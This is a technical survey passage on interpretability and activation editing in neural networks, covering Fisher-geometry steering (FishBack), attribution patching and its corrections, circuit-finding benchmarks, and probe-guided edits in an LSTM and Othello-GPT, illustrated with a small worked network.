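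Identifying the responsible units is even harder across many inputs. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most promotes a given concept separately for each text. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. They became more similar in later layers, but their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 for most models. A direction computed on one text kept at most about 40% of its alignment with the concept on another. The units that promote a concept in one text may therefore differ from those that promote it in another.

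### Measuring an edit by its effect on the output

Like the margin gradient, the shortest edit depends on the scale of each unit, which is partly arbitrary. Unit 3 currently accounts for 64% of the change in the margin, but if h2 were scaled down to a tenth, unit 2 would account for 95%.

Any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates, with a compensating change downstream, leaves a model's behaviour intact but can change the distances between activations, as Picozzi (2026) notes in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Output probabilities don't depend on those coordinates, so they are a better basis for measuring the size of an edit.

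The standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. For a small edit d it is approximately

½ dᵀGd, with G = JᵀHJ and H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

H is the same matrix that converts derivatives of logits into derivatives of probabilities, and statisticians call it the Fisher information of the softmax. Multiplying it by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right expresses it in terms of the hidden activations. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty at the last hidden state and interprets dᵀGd as the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore incurs no penalty, and changing the logit of a token with almost no probability incurs very little.

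The earliest of these results, which *FishBack* credits to *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), covers only the output layer. It starts from an exact formula for the KL divergence between two softmax outputs. *FishBack* extends the geometry to earlier layers, where researchers usually make edits.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, look for the edit that changes a chosen quantity by ρ at the lowest cost. If q is the gradient of that quantity, the answer is

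d = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

If G is replaced by the identity matrix, the formula gives the shortest edit again, ρq / |q|². In the small network, q is the margin gradient and ρ is 1. The edit with the lowest estimated KL divergence is then (−0.02, 0.16, 0.18, −0.06), which is about a quarter longer than the shortest edit. It keeps C's probability constant to first order, while the shortest edit raises it. Its estimated KL divergence is 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the shortest edit, and rerunning the network gives 0.101 and 0.102. The difference is small because the network has only one bystander class, whereas a language model has tens of thousands.

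Minimizing a quantity other than length doesn't make the answer unique. In the small network, G has rank 2, so edits in two dimensions add nothing to that quantity to second order. Wang and colleagues break ties by choosing the shortest of the edits that minimize it.

The formula's estimate of the KL divergence is also accurate only for small changes. If there are two classes and the target trails by 11 logits, the formula estimates that closing the gap produces a KL divergence of 0.001. The true value is 0.69, because the formula treats the target's probability as fixed at its initial value of about 0.00002. The formula's direction seems to stay accurate for larger changes than its KL estimate does. In synthetic models where Wang and colleagues could compute the exact optimum, the formula's direction was almost identical to it, even for steps at least 80 times longer than those for which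 their bound guarantees the KL estimate.

### FishBack on three language models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions per position, and on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096. The task was to change the form of the next verb, such as from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They used web text passages where the model's three most likely next tokens were all verb forms of this kind. They then used each method to raise the wanted form's share of the probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They measured the off-target effect as the KL divergence over all the other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

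Wang and colleagues could compute G exactly for GPT-2 Small. Its effective number of dimensions had a median of 18 in layer 3 and 131 in layer 11, and no multiple of the identity matrix approximated it well. This is better evidence for large insensitive regions than the variation of activations, because it comes from the network's derivatives. They describe these regions as nearly but not exactly null. The residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, help keep the effect of a direction from vanishing completely.

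For the larger models, they estimated G's 50 strongest directions without building the matrix. They computed J once, at the starting activations, and updated only the probabilities and the gradient q at each of 30 steps. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, apparently because each new estimate of J added noise.

The edits they applied differ from the closed formula because, on some inputs, its solution has such a small component along q that reaching the target would take enormous steps. They held the component of each step along q fixed and used the formula only for the perpendicular component. Their Euclidean version omits the perpendicular component and is otherwise the same.

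The table gives each alternative's off-target KL divergence divided by FishBack's, when both methods give the wanted verb form the same share. A value above 1 favours FishBack. The first number is the median, and the range covers the middle half of the cases. CAA adds the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.

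| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03) | 2.22 (0.88–5.66) | 1.77 (0.94–5.19) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89) | 3.50 (1.63–10.98) | 2.93 (1.38–8.47) |
| Euclidean version | 1.30 (1.03–1.82) | 1.79 (0.90–5.13) | 2.45 (1.38–4.84) |
| Best of five baselines, chosen for each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63) | 1.64 (0.75–4.35) | 1.49 (0.89–4.29) |

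FishBack's median advantage over the five baselines ranged from 1.42 to 6.52 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.77 to 3.61 on the larger models. But CAA did better than FishBack in more than a quarter of the cases on every model. The comparison with the Euclidean version isolates the contribution of G, which is modest on GPT-2 Small.

The ratios cover only cases in which both methods reached the wanted share. ActAdd reached 13% of its targets in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its figures there cover only those cases. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of the targets, depending on the layer, and its Euclidean version reached 23% to 36%. On the last GPT-2 layer tested, the Euclidean version reached 100% and FishBack reached 91%.

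The benefit also faded with depth in the larger models. About three quarters of the way through the network, only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B remained statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being less uneven at those layers, so that correcting for it helps less. The benefit persisted on GPT-2 Small, where G stays very uneven throughout.

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the output layer's cost at an earlier layer without carrying it back through the Jacobian. This made the off-target effect 1.35 to 3.56 times as large as FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, but the results for Llama-3-8B were inconclusive.

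### Predicting the saving in advance

The cost matrix G can also be used to predict how much the Fisher direction will reduce the cost of an edit. For any direction u, the cost per squared unit of wanted change is uᵀGu / (q·u)². Before making any edit, Picozzi computes this for the Euclidean direction q and the Fisher direction, then divides the first by the second. In the small network the ratio is 0.093/0.089, or about 1.04.

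Picozzi compared this prediction with 3,515 measurements on 11 models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted saving was 0.967. The measured saving fell further below the prediction as the edits grew, averaging 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted saving at the three edit sizes tested.

Picozzi also ran both methods as loops that recomputed their directions after every step. The Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher paths to reach the same change. These reductions are far larger than FishBack's, but the two experiments measure divergence differently. Picozzi adds up the divergence between successive outputs over the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues compare only the final output with the original and leave out the verb forms. The models and tasks also differ.

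An edit for a single prompt has limited use, so Picozzi also computed shared edits from four prompts, with G averaged over four other texts whose continuations the edit was meant to preserve. In all 24 settings, the edits shifted the model's preferences in the wanted direction on average over eight unseen prompts. They disturbed the protected texts about a sixth to a third as much as Euclidean edits did.

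These methods still depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. G is nearly impossible to invert, so Picozzi, like Wang and colleagues, adds a small multiple of another matrix to G before inverting. If that matrix is the identity, the result again depends on how the network scales and mixes its activations. Picozzi found that changing coordinates left the direction the same if the added matrix was transformed to match, but shifted it substantially if the matrix was reset to the identity.

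### When exact inversion does worse

The pseudo-inverse can give a poor edit even when it is computed correctly. J pairs directions in the hidden layer with directions in the output, and each pair has a strength called a singular value. The pseudo-inverse divides by these strengths, so producing an output change of 1 along a direction with strength 0.01 takes a step of 100. A small error in a weak direction can therefore dominate the edit, and a step that long leaves the region where the first-order prediction holds.

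A comparison in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) shows how badly inversion can fail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Chalnev et al. added 50,000 different vectors to a layer of Gemma-2-2B, generated text with each and measured how the features in the text changed. They then fitted a linear map M from vectors to changes in features. M is a statistical fit to the effects of sizeable edits rather than a Jacobian, but using M involves the same problem of finding a vector that produces a wanted change.

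Using the pseudo-inverse of M should raise the chosen feature while changing the others as little as possible. The cruder method uses only that feature's column of M. This column is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the feature, but using it alone ignores the effects on all other features. The cruder method also subtracts a fixed correction for changes that occurred no matter which vector was added.

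Another language model rated the generated texts for topic and coherence on nine steering tasks, and Chalnev and colleagues multiplied the two ratings. The cruder method won on all nine, averaging 0.36 against 0.12 for the pseudo-inverse. On steering towards London, it scored 0.54 and the pseudo-inverse 0.07. Adding a simple difference of activations also beat the pseudo-inverse on average, with a score of 0.22.

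They explain this partly by how they collected the data. They scaled every vector so that it worsened the model's predictions by the same amount. Vectors with many side effects were scaled down more, so their effects in M were smaller, and a single column already favoured directions with few side effects. That advantage is specific to their fitted map, and the fixed correction may also have helped, so the result doesn't show that inverting a true Jacobian would fail as badly. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Activation Flow*. They found that keeping only the Jacobian's strongest singular directions usually transferred better to new questions than hitting the target logits exactly.

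## Predicted effects compared with measured effects

Researchers can check a gradient's first-order prediction by making the edit, rerunning the network, and measuring the change. In language models, they have done this for thousands of components, one at a time. A component can be a single unit, a layer's whole output, or an attention head, which is a part of a layer that copies information between token positions.

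### Measuring an effect and estimating it

Activation patching measures how much one component matters to an answer. Kramár and colleagues use a pair of prompts that each name a city and leave its country blank, one for Barcelona and one for Beijing. With such a pair, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record a score, such as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China".
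3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the new score.

Steps 3 and 4 have to be repeated for each component, so measuring n components takes n + 2 runs for every pair of prompts.

Attribution patching keeps the first two forward passes of activation patching but replaces all the reruns with one backward pass from the score to compute the gradient times the difference in activation for every component. For 10,000 components, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 10,002 forward passes for activation patching.

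Some scores can measure an edit's effect but can't be used to estimate it from a gradient. The KL divergence from the original output is a natural measure of change, but before any edit it is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that attribution patching then gives zero for every component, and uses scores such as the logit difference instead.

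The estimate also depends on whether the gradient is taken with respect to a neuron's value before or after its activation function. Patching the neuron at either point gives the same measured effect, but Kramár and colleagues use the value after the function because the score's dependence on it is closer to linear.

### Two errors in the small network

Suppose an editor lowers h1 by 3 in the small network, from 2 to −1. The margin of B over A starts at −1 and rises by 2 for every 1 that h1 falls, so the predicted margin is −1 + 6 = 5. Rerunning the network gives a margin of 3, because unit u1 switches off once h1 reaches zero and the last third of the edit has no effect.

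Suppose the editor instead raises h4 by 4, from 1 to 5. B's logit has a derivative of 1 with respect to h4, so its predicted value is 3 + 4 = 7. The measured value is 15, because the inactive unit u4 switches on when h4 passes 3 and adds 4 to B's logit for each further increase of 1 in h4. The prediction also gets the winning class wrong. The predicted logits are 4 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so C should win, but the measured logits are 15 for B and 10 for C.

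Both errors come from saturation, where a function is flat and no longer responds to its input. The gradient overestimates the effect when the edit ends on the flat part and underestimates it when the edit starts there. Underestimates do more harm to a search for important units. A researcher who tests the highest-ranked units will soon catch the overestimates, as Kramár and colleagues note, but will never test a unit whose estimate is close to zero.

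### A weak correlation and a good circuit

Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and measured effects of edges in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. An edge is the contribution that one component passes to a later one. The correlation was weak, and a straight line fitted to the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

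The fitted line had a slope of 0.531 and an R² of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. When two sets of numbers are equally spread, the slope of a least-squares line through them equals their correlation, so we would expect a slope of about one half even if the gradient did not generally overestimate effects. The slope alone therefore doesn't show that the gradient makes effects look about twice as large as they are, which is how they interpreted it.

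Their study of the outliers is better evidence. They gradually moved an edge's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other and recorded the score along the way. The score rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so predictions from the initial slope overestimated the total change, as they do for h1.

Even so, the estimates were good at finding circuits, the sets of edges that a model uses for a task. Syed and colleagues ranked all edges by the absolute value of their estimates and compared the top-ranked edges with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of the tasks, the ranking matched the circuits better than ACDC did, a much slower search that removes edges one at a time and measures the result.

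The two findings are compatible because finding a circuit only requires the important edges to rank above the others. Suppose two edges have measured effects of 1 and 0.9, hundreds of others have effects near zero, and the gradient estimates 3 and 0.4 for the first two. Both estimates are badly wrong, but these edges still rank first if the estimates for the others are below 0.4. The indirect-object task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave an apple to someone, and has to answer "Mary", gave a similar result. Only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

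Matching the hand-made circuits is also a different test from predicting the measured effects, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are imperfect. The result supports using the gradient to choose candidates, but gives less support to using it to decide how far to move them, since that depends on the size of the effect. Running ACDC on only the edges the gradient ranked highly further improved the match with the hand-made circuits.

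### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses. They traced the misses to two causes, proposed a fix for each, and called the combined method AtP*.

Saturated attention is one reason predicted effects differ from measured effects. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token position with a key vector from each available position. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information the head takes from each position. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. For example, if there are only two positions and their scores differ by 10, the higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.99995. A patch that reverses the difference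 moves nearly all the weight to the other position, but the gradient predicts that the first weight will fall by only 0.0009.

The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the running sum of layer outputs called the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that take its contribution as input. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

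Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, it no longer hides the direct effect of 10.

The three largest misses among neurons that GradDrop had corrected in Pythia-12B partly support the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have another explanation, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

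The AtP* paper compares methods by the number of forward passes each took to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative tested, including patching random groups of components, and AtP* needed fewer still. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects often cancel on one prompt but not on another.

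Any gradient method can miss components with large effects, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest estimated effects, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the gradient method missed.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

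Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. Their method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass treats several quantities as constants:

- the number by which a normalisation layer divides the activations
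- the attention weights
- the ratio of an activation function's output to its input

Where the model multiplies two signals together, the method also halves what flows back, which prevents it from counting the same contribution twice.

The rule for normalisation shows why this can help. A normalisation layer divides its input vector by a measure of the vector's length, so making the whole vector longer doesn't change the layer's output. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, even if the vector is essential to the classifier's answer. The rule treats the divisor as a constant, so the vector is credited with its contribution.

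Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the outputs of the MLPs, the blocks that contain a transformer's neurons. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the method's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

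The near-zero correlation for the ordinary gradient is less concerning when editing single units. Patching a block's whole output is a much larger change than patching one neuron, so nonlinearity can make the gradient's estimate less accurate. The new method's high correlation shows that its estimates tend to rise with the measured effects, but not that the two are equal.

The new rules would not fix either error in the small network. A ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, so the modified pass gives the ordinary gradient. Holding the attention weights constant also gives every query and key a score of zero, because they affect the output only through those weights. The method therefore can't find the queries and keys that AtP* recovers.

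Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied the same kind of backward pass to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons on 300 sentence pairs. They then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs by keeping the top neurons and setting the rest to their average activations.

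About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the logit difference between the two verb forms. Averaging the ordinary gradient over ten points between two inputs took ten backward passes instead of one and ranked the neurons less well. Because the test resets many neurons together, it supports the ranking more strongly than the predicted effect of any single neuron.

### Adding the curvature

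A first-order prediction leaves out the curvature of the response. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a patch δ as

½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the patched activations. Software can calculate the first term without building H. It computes the first-order estimate g·δ, where g is the gradient, and differentiates this number again to get Hδ. Multiplying the result by δ and halving it gives the term.

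For large patches the remainder matters too, so a second version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at each step. In theory, the upper bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

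| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. The correction barely helps on factual recall in the two largest models. Adding up smaller and smaller steps along the path of a patch must eventually give its exact effect, so errors near 50% after five steps suggest that the response changes very abruptly somewhere on that path, or that the estimate and the measurement are not for quite the same change.

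Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not from the patched neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based only on the neuron's curvature produced errors above 750%. For neurons, the full correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% when Zhang and Wang patched the value before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% when they patched the value after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to the nearly linear response to the later value. People who edit hidden units normally change this later value.

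The size of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate can also indicate when the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%. This flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, the ratio correctly identified a problem with a head that ranks 7th by measured effect but only 27th by the gradient, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction raised its rank to 12th.

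Both the correction and the warning score need an extra backward pass for each component, whereas measuring a component's effect exactly by activation patching takes one forward pass. Patching therefore gives a more accurate result with less computation. The second-order term is more useful for explaining where the errors come from.

The second-order term would not explain the errors in the small network, however. A ReLU network has no curvature except at the points where a ReLU switches, so this term is zero. Taking several steps does help. With five steps, the estimate of zB after raising h4 by 4 increases from 7 to 13.4, closer to the true value of 15.

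### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Zhang and colleagues noticed that on any one prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, first measures a small sample of neurons that covers large and small estimates equally. It then adds the median error in the sample to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, and uses its remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

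Guided-AP used 256 measurements per layer in models whose layers contain up to tens of thousands of neurons. The comparison method spent the same running time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. On three language tasks, Guided-AP's average error was lower than the comparison method's by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

These gains matter more for mapping a whole layer than for choosing a few units. In Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects. After Guided-AP, the errors there added up to about 1% of the total size of the measured effects.

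The sample of measured neurons has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimates for unmeasured neurons by the median error of only the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. Neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from the rest.

Errors can also recur across prompts. In two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and used it to correct the head's average estimated effect over new ones. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They suspect that choosing which heads to measure by the size of their estimates biased the training measurements. Where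 the correction helped, it had to be used on an estimated 500 to 2,700 new prompts before it saved more work than it required.

### Rankings on a shared benchmark

Most of these studies use their own tasks and error measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and four main models. Each method ranks the edges of a model. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% of edges, the top 0.2% and so on. Each time, it replaces the activations on all other edges with those from a different prompt and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. One of its scores is the average gap between the reduced model and the full one, so zero is best.

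*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later round in which three teams submitted eight ranking methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and changed how it selected edges from the ranking. The table shows the gap for methods from both rounds.

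| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Measured effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Gradient at one point | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gradient averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Gradient averaged between two activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
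| Average of four methods (later round) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Discarding edges with unstable signs (later round) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging the gradient along the line between two inputs works best overall, though the gradient at a single point is often competitive. The methods from the later round usually matched or improved on the earlier ones, but discarding edges with unstable signs did much worse than the simple gradient for Llama on multiple-choice questions. Arora and colleagues later reported that relevance propagation is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

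Exact measurements sometimes give much worse rankings than estimates. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit and found that measured effects were worse than a random ranking at separating its true edges from false ones. They suggest this happened because the measurements were so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because measuring edges one at a time misses the effects of changing many together. The second reason also helps explain how estimates that correlate poorly with measured effects can still recover circuits.

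A method can also rank well on a benchmark but poorly predict the effect of a single edit. Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM, which modifies gradients to find better circuits, estimates the effects of single attention heads. It was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

### Predicting edits from correlations

All these methods use derivatives. A common alternative is to find features whose activations correlate with a behaviour and edit those. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether these correlations predict the results of edits, using features from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

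Guo and colleagues first argue that correlations can't settle the question in general, because two networks can give identical outputs for every naturally occurring activation and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activations in a new direction. For example, if unit 3 of the small network is zero on every natural input, multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 would not change any observed output. The difference wouldn't show up in any correlation, but raising the unit would have 100 times the effect.

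Each experiment set one feature to zero and recorded whether the log-probability of the correct answer rose or fell. Among the edits that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe fitted to natural activations was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. The probe's design probably accounts for part of this gap, because it reads only the last token position and so predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the text.

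Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature with the highest observational score barely changes this, while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the second edit is only a quarter as large. The effects predicted from the gradient are close to the measured ones in both cases. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it shows that such a case is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

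### One linearisation on ImageNet

The gradient often predicts the sign of an effect correctly, but a single calculation may still fail to find an edit that changes a classifier's answer. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) tested such edits on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. The method represents each network at a given image by a matrix with one row per class. The matrix contains derivatives with respect to the input values, multiplied by those values, and an extra column for the contributions of the constants that the layers add. A linear program, which optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, then uses the matrix to compute an edit that should change the class, but none of the 54 edits did so.

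The edits changed the input images, not the hidden units, so the failure is only indirect evidence about hidden layers. A likely cause is the same as in the small network. A deep image classifier has so many ReLUs that a change large enough to alter the class will almost certainly switch some of them on or off.

A single linearisation is sometimes enough, however. Armenta makes some of the adversarial images for the same three networks with FGSM, an attack that takes one step based on one gradient.

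## Edits where the correct internal value is known

In some experiments, the researcher knows what the hidden layer should encode, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or which discs lie on a game board. The researcher can then edit the layer to correct that information and check whether the network behaves as the corrected information requires. A changed answer alone doesn't show whether an edit put the right information into the layer.

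### Following the gradient of a probe

Most of these experiments use the same procedure:

1. Run the network on many inputs, store the activations h, and label each one with the true value of the property.
2. Train a probe to predict the property from h, leaving the network's weights alone.
3. Run the network on a new input up to the chosen layer, and compute the probe's error L against the value that the property ought to have.
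4. Move the activations a short way against the gradient of this error: h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h, where α is the step size.
5. Let the rest of the network continue from h′.

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b and applies a sigmoid to get a probability p. If the correct label s is 1 or 0 and L is the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to h is (p − s)w, so the edit is α(s − p)w. Every edit lies along the probe's weight vector w and shrinks as the probe's prediction approaches the correct label.

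This gradient comes from the probe, not from the class logits or the class Jacobian J, but J still determines how the edit changes the answer. If g is the gradient of the margin, the edit changes the margin by about α(s − p) g·w. The edit can therefore improve the probe's prediction without changing the margin, if w is at right angles to g, or while making the answer worse, if g·w has the wrong sign.

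For example, suppose the small network has a fifth unit that always has the same activation as h2 but has no outgoing connections. Both units equal 2 when some property is present and 1 when it is absent, so a probe can read the property perfectly from either one. If the probe reads h2, the edit raises h2 from 1 to 2 and the network switches from A to B. If it reads the copy, the edit raises the copy and all the logits stay the same. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the probe reads the property from units that the later layers don't use.

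### Singular and plural verbs

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used this method to correct a language model that sometimes chose the wrong form of a verb. An English verb agrees in number with its subject even when nouns of a different number come between them, and those nouns often cause models to make errors. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries two vectors forward in each layer, a hidden state and a memory cell.

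They first used probes to find out where the model went wrong. In the second layer's memory cell, a probe identified the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the model preferred the correct verb, and 65% in sentences where the model preferred the wrong one. Probes trained separately for each word position showed a difference between the two groups of sentences at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

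Giulianelli and colleagues therefore made the edit immediately after the model had read the subject. They used four probes, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers. They chose a step size of 0.5 by experiment. The model then read the rest of the sentence without further edits. The table shows how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

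| Test sentences | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 41 original sentences | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense variants with the same grammar | 70.7% | 75.6% |

There are few sentences, so the gain is only three more correct answers on the originals and 18 more on the variants. The variants are the better evidence, although each set of nine shares one sentence structure.

One example sentence begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the model scored "suggest" higher than "suggests" by 0.06 on a logarithmic scale. Afterwards it scored "suggests" higher by 0.75. The score of "suggests", the correct form, rose by 0.06, so nearly all of the change came from a lower score for "suggest". The scores of the words in between moved by less than 0.03.

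The correction also lasted: at later words, probes identified the right grammatical number more accurately than without the edit, even from unedited parts of the LSTM. This is good evidence that the model carried the corrected information forward and used it to choose the verb.

The procedure needs the correct answer in advance, so it tests whether researchers can control the model but doesn't let them fix unknown errors. Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, tried to remove this requirement by computing the gradient from the model's own prediction error or uncertainty, and found only minor improvements.

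### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

A game board has many more properties to correct, and the rules of the game determine exactly which moves are legal next. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer named Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

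Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. These probes are nonlinear, so their gradients change with h and must be recomputed after every step.

To flip a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board, researchers adjusted the activations along the gradient of the probe's error for that square until the probe's output changed to the new colour. Later layers tend to undo a single edit of this kind, because each of the model's eight layers copies information from earlier moves, where the activations still describe the original board. In one example, the probe's output returned to the old colour at the sixth layer after an edit at the fifth. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the same explanation for why editing one layer has a weaker,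 though still positive, effect.

Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. Earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and if the edits start too late, too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves.

The test used 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. If the edited board allows N legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The edits reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones.

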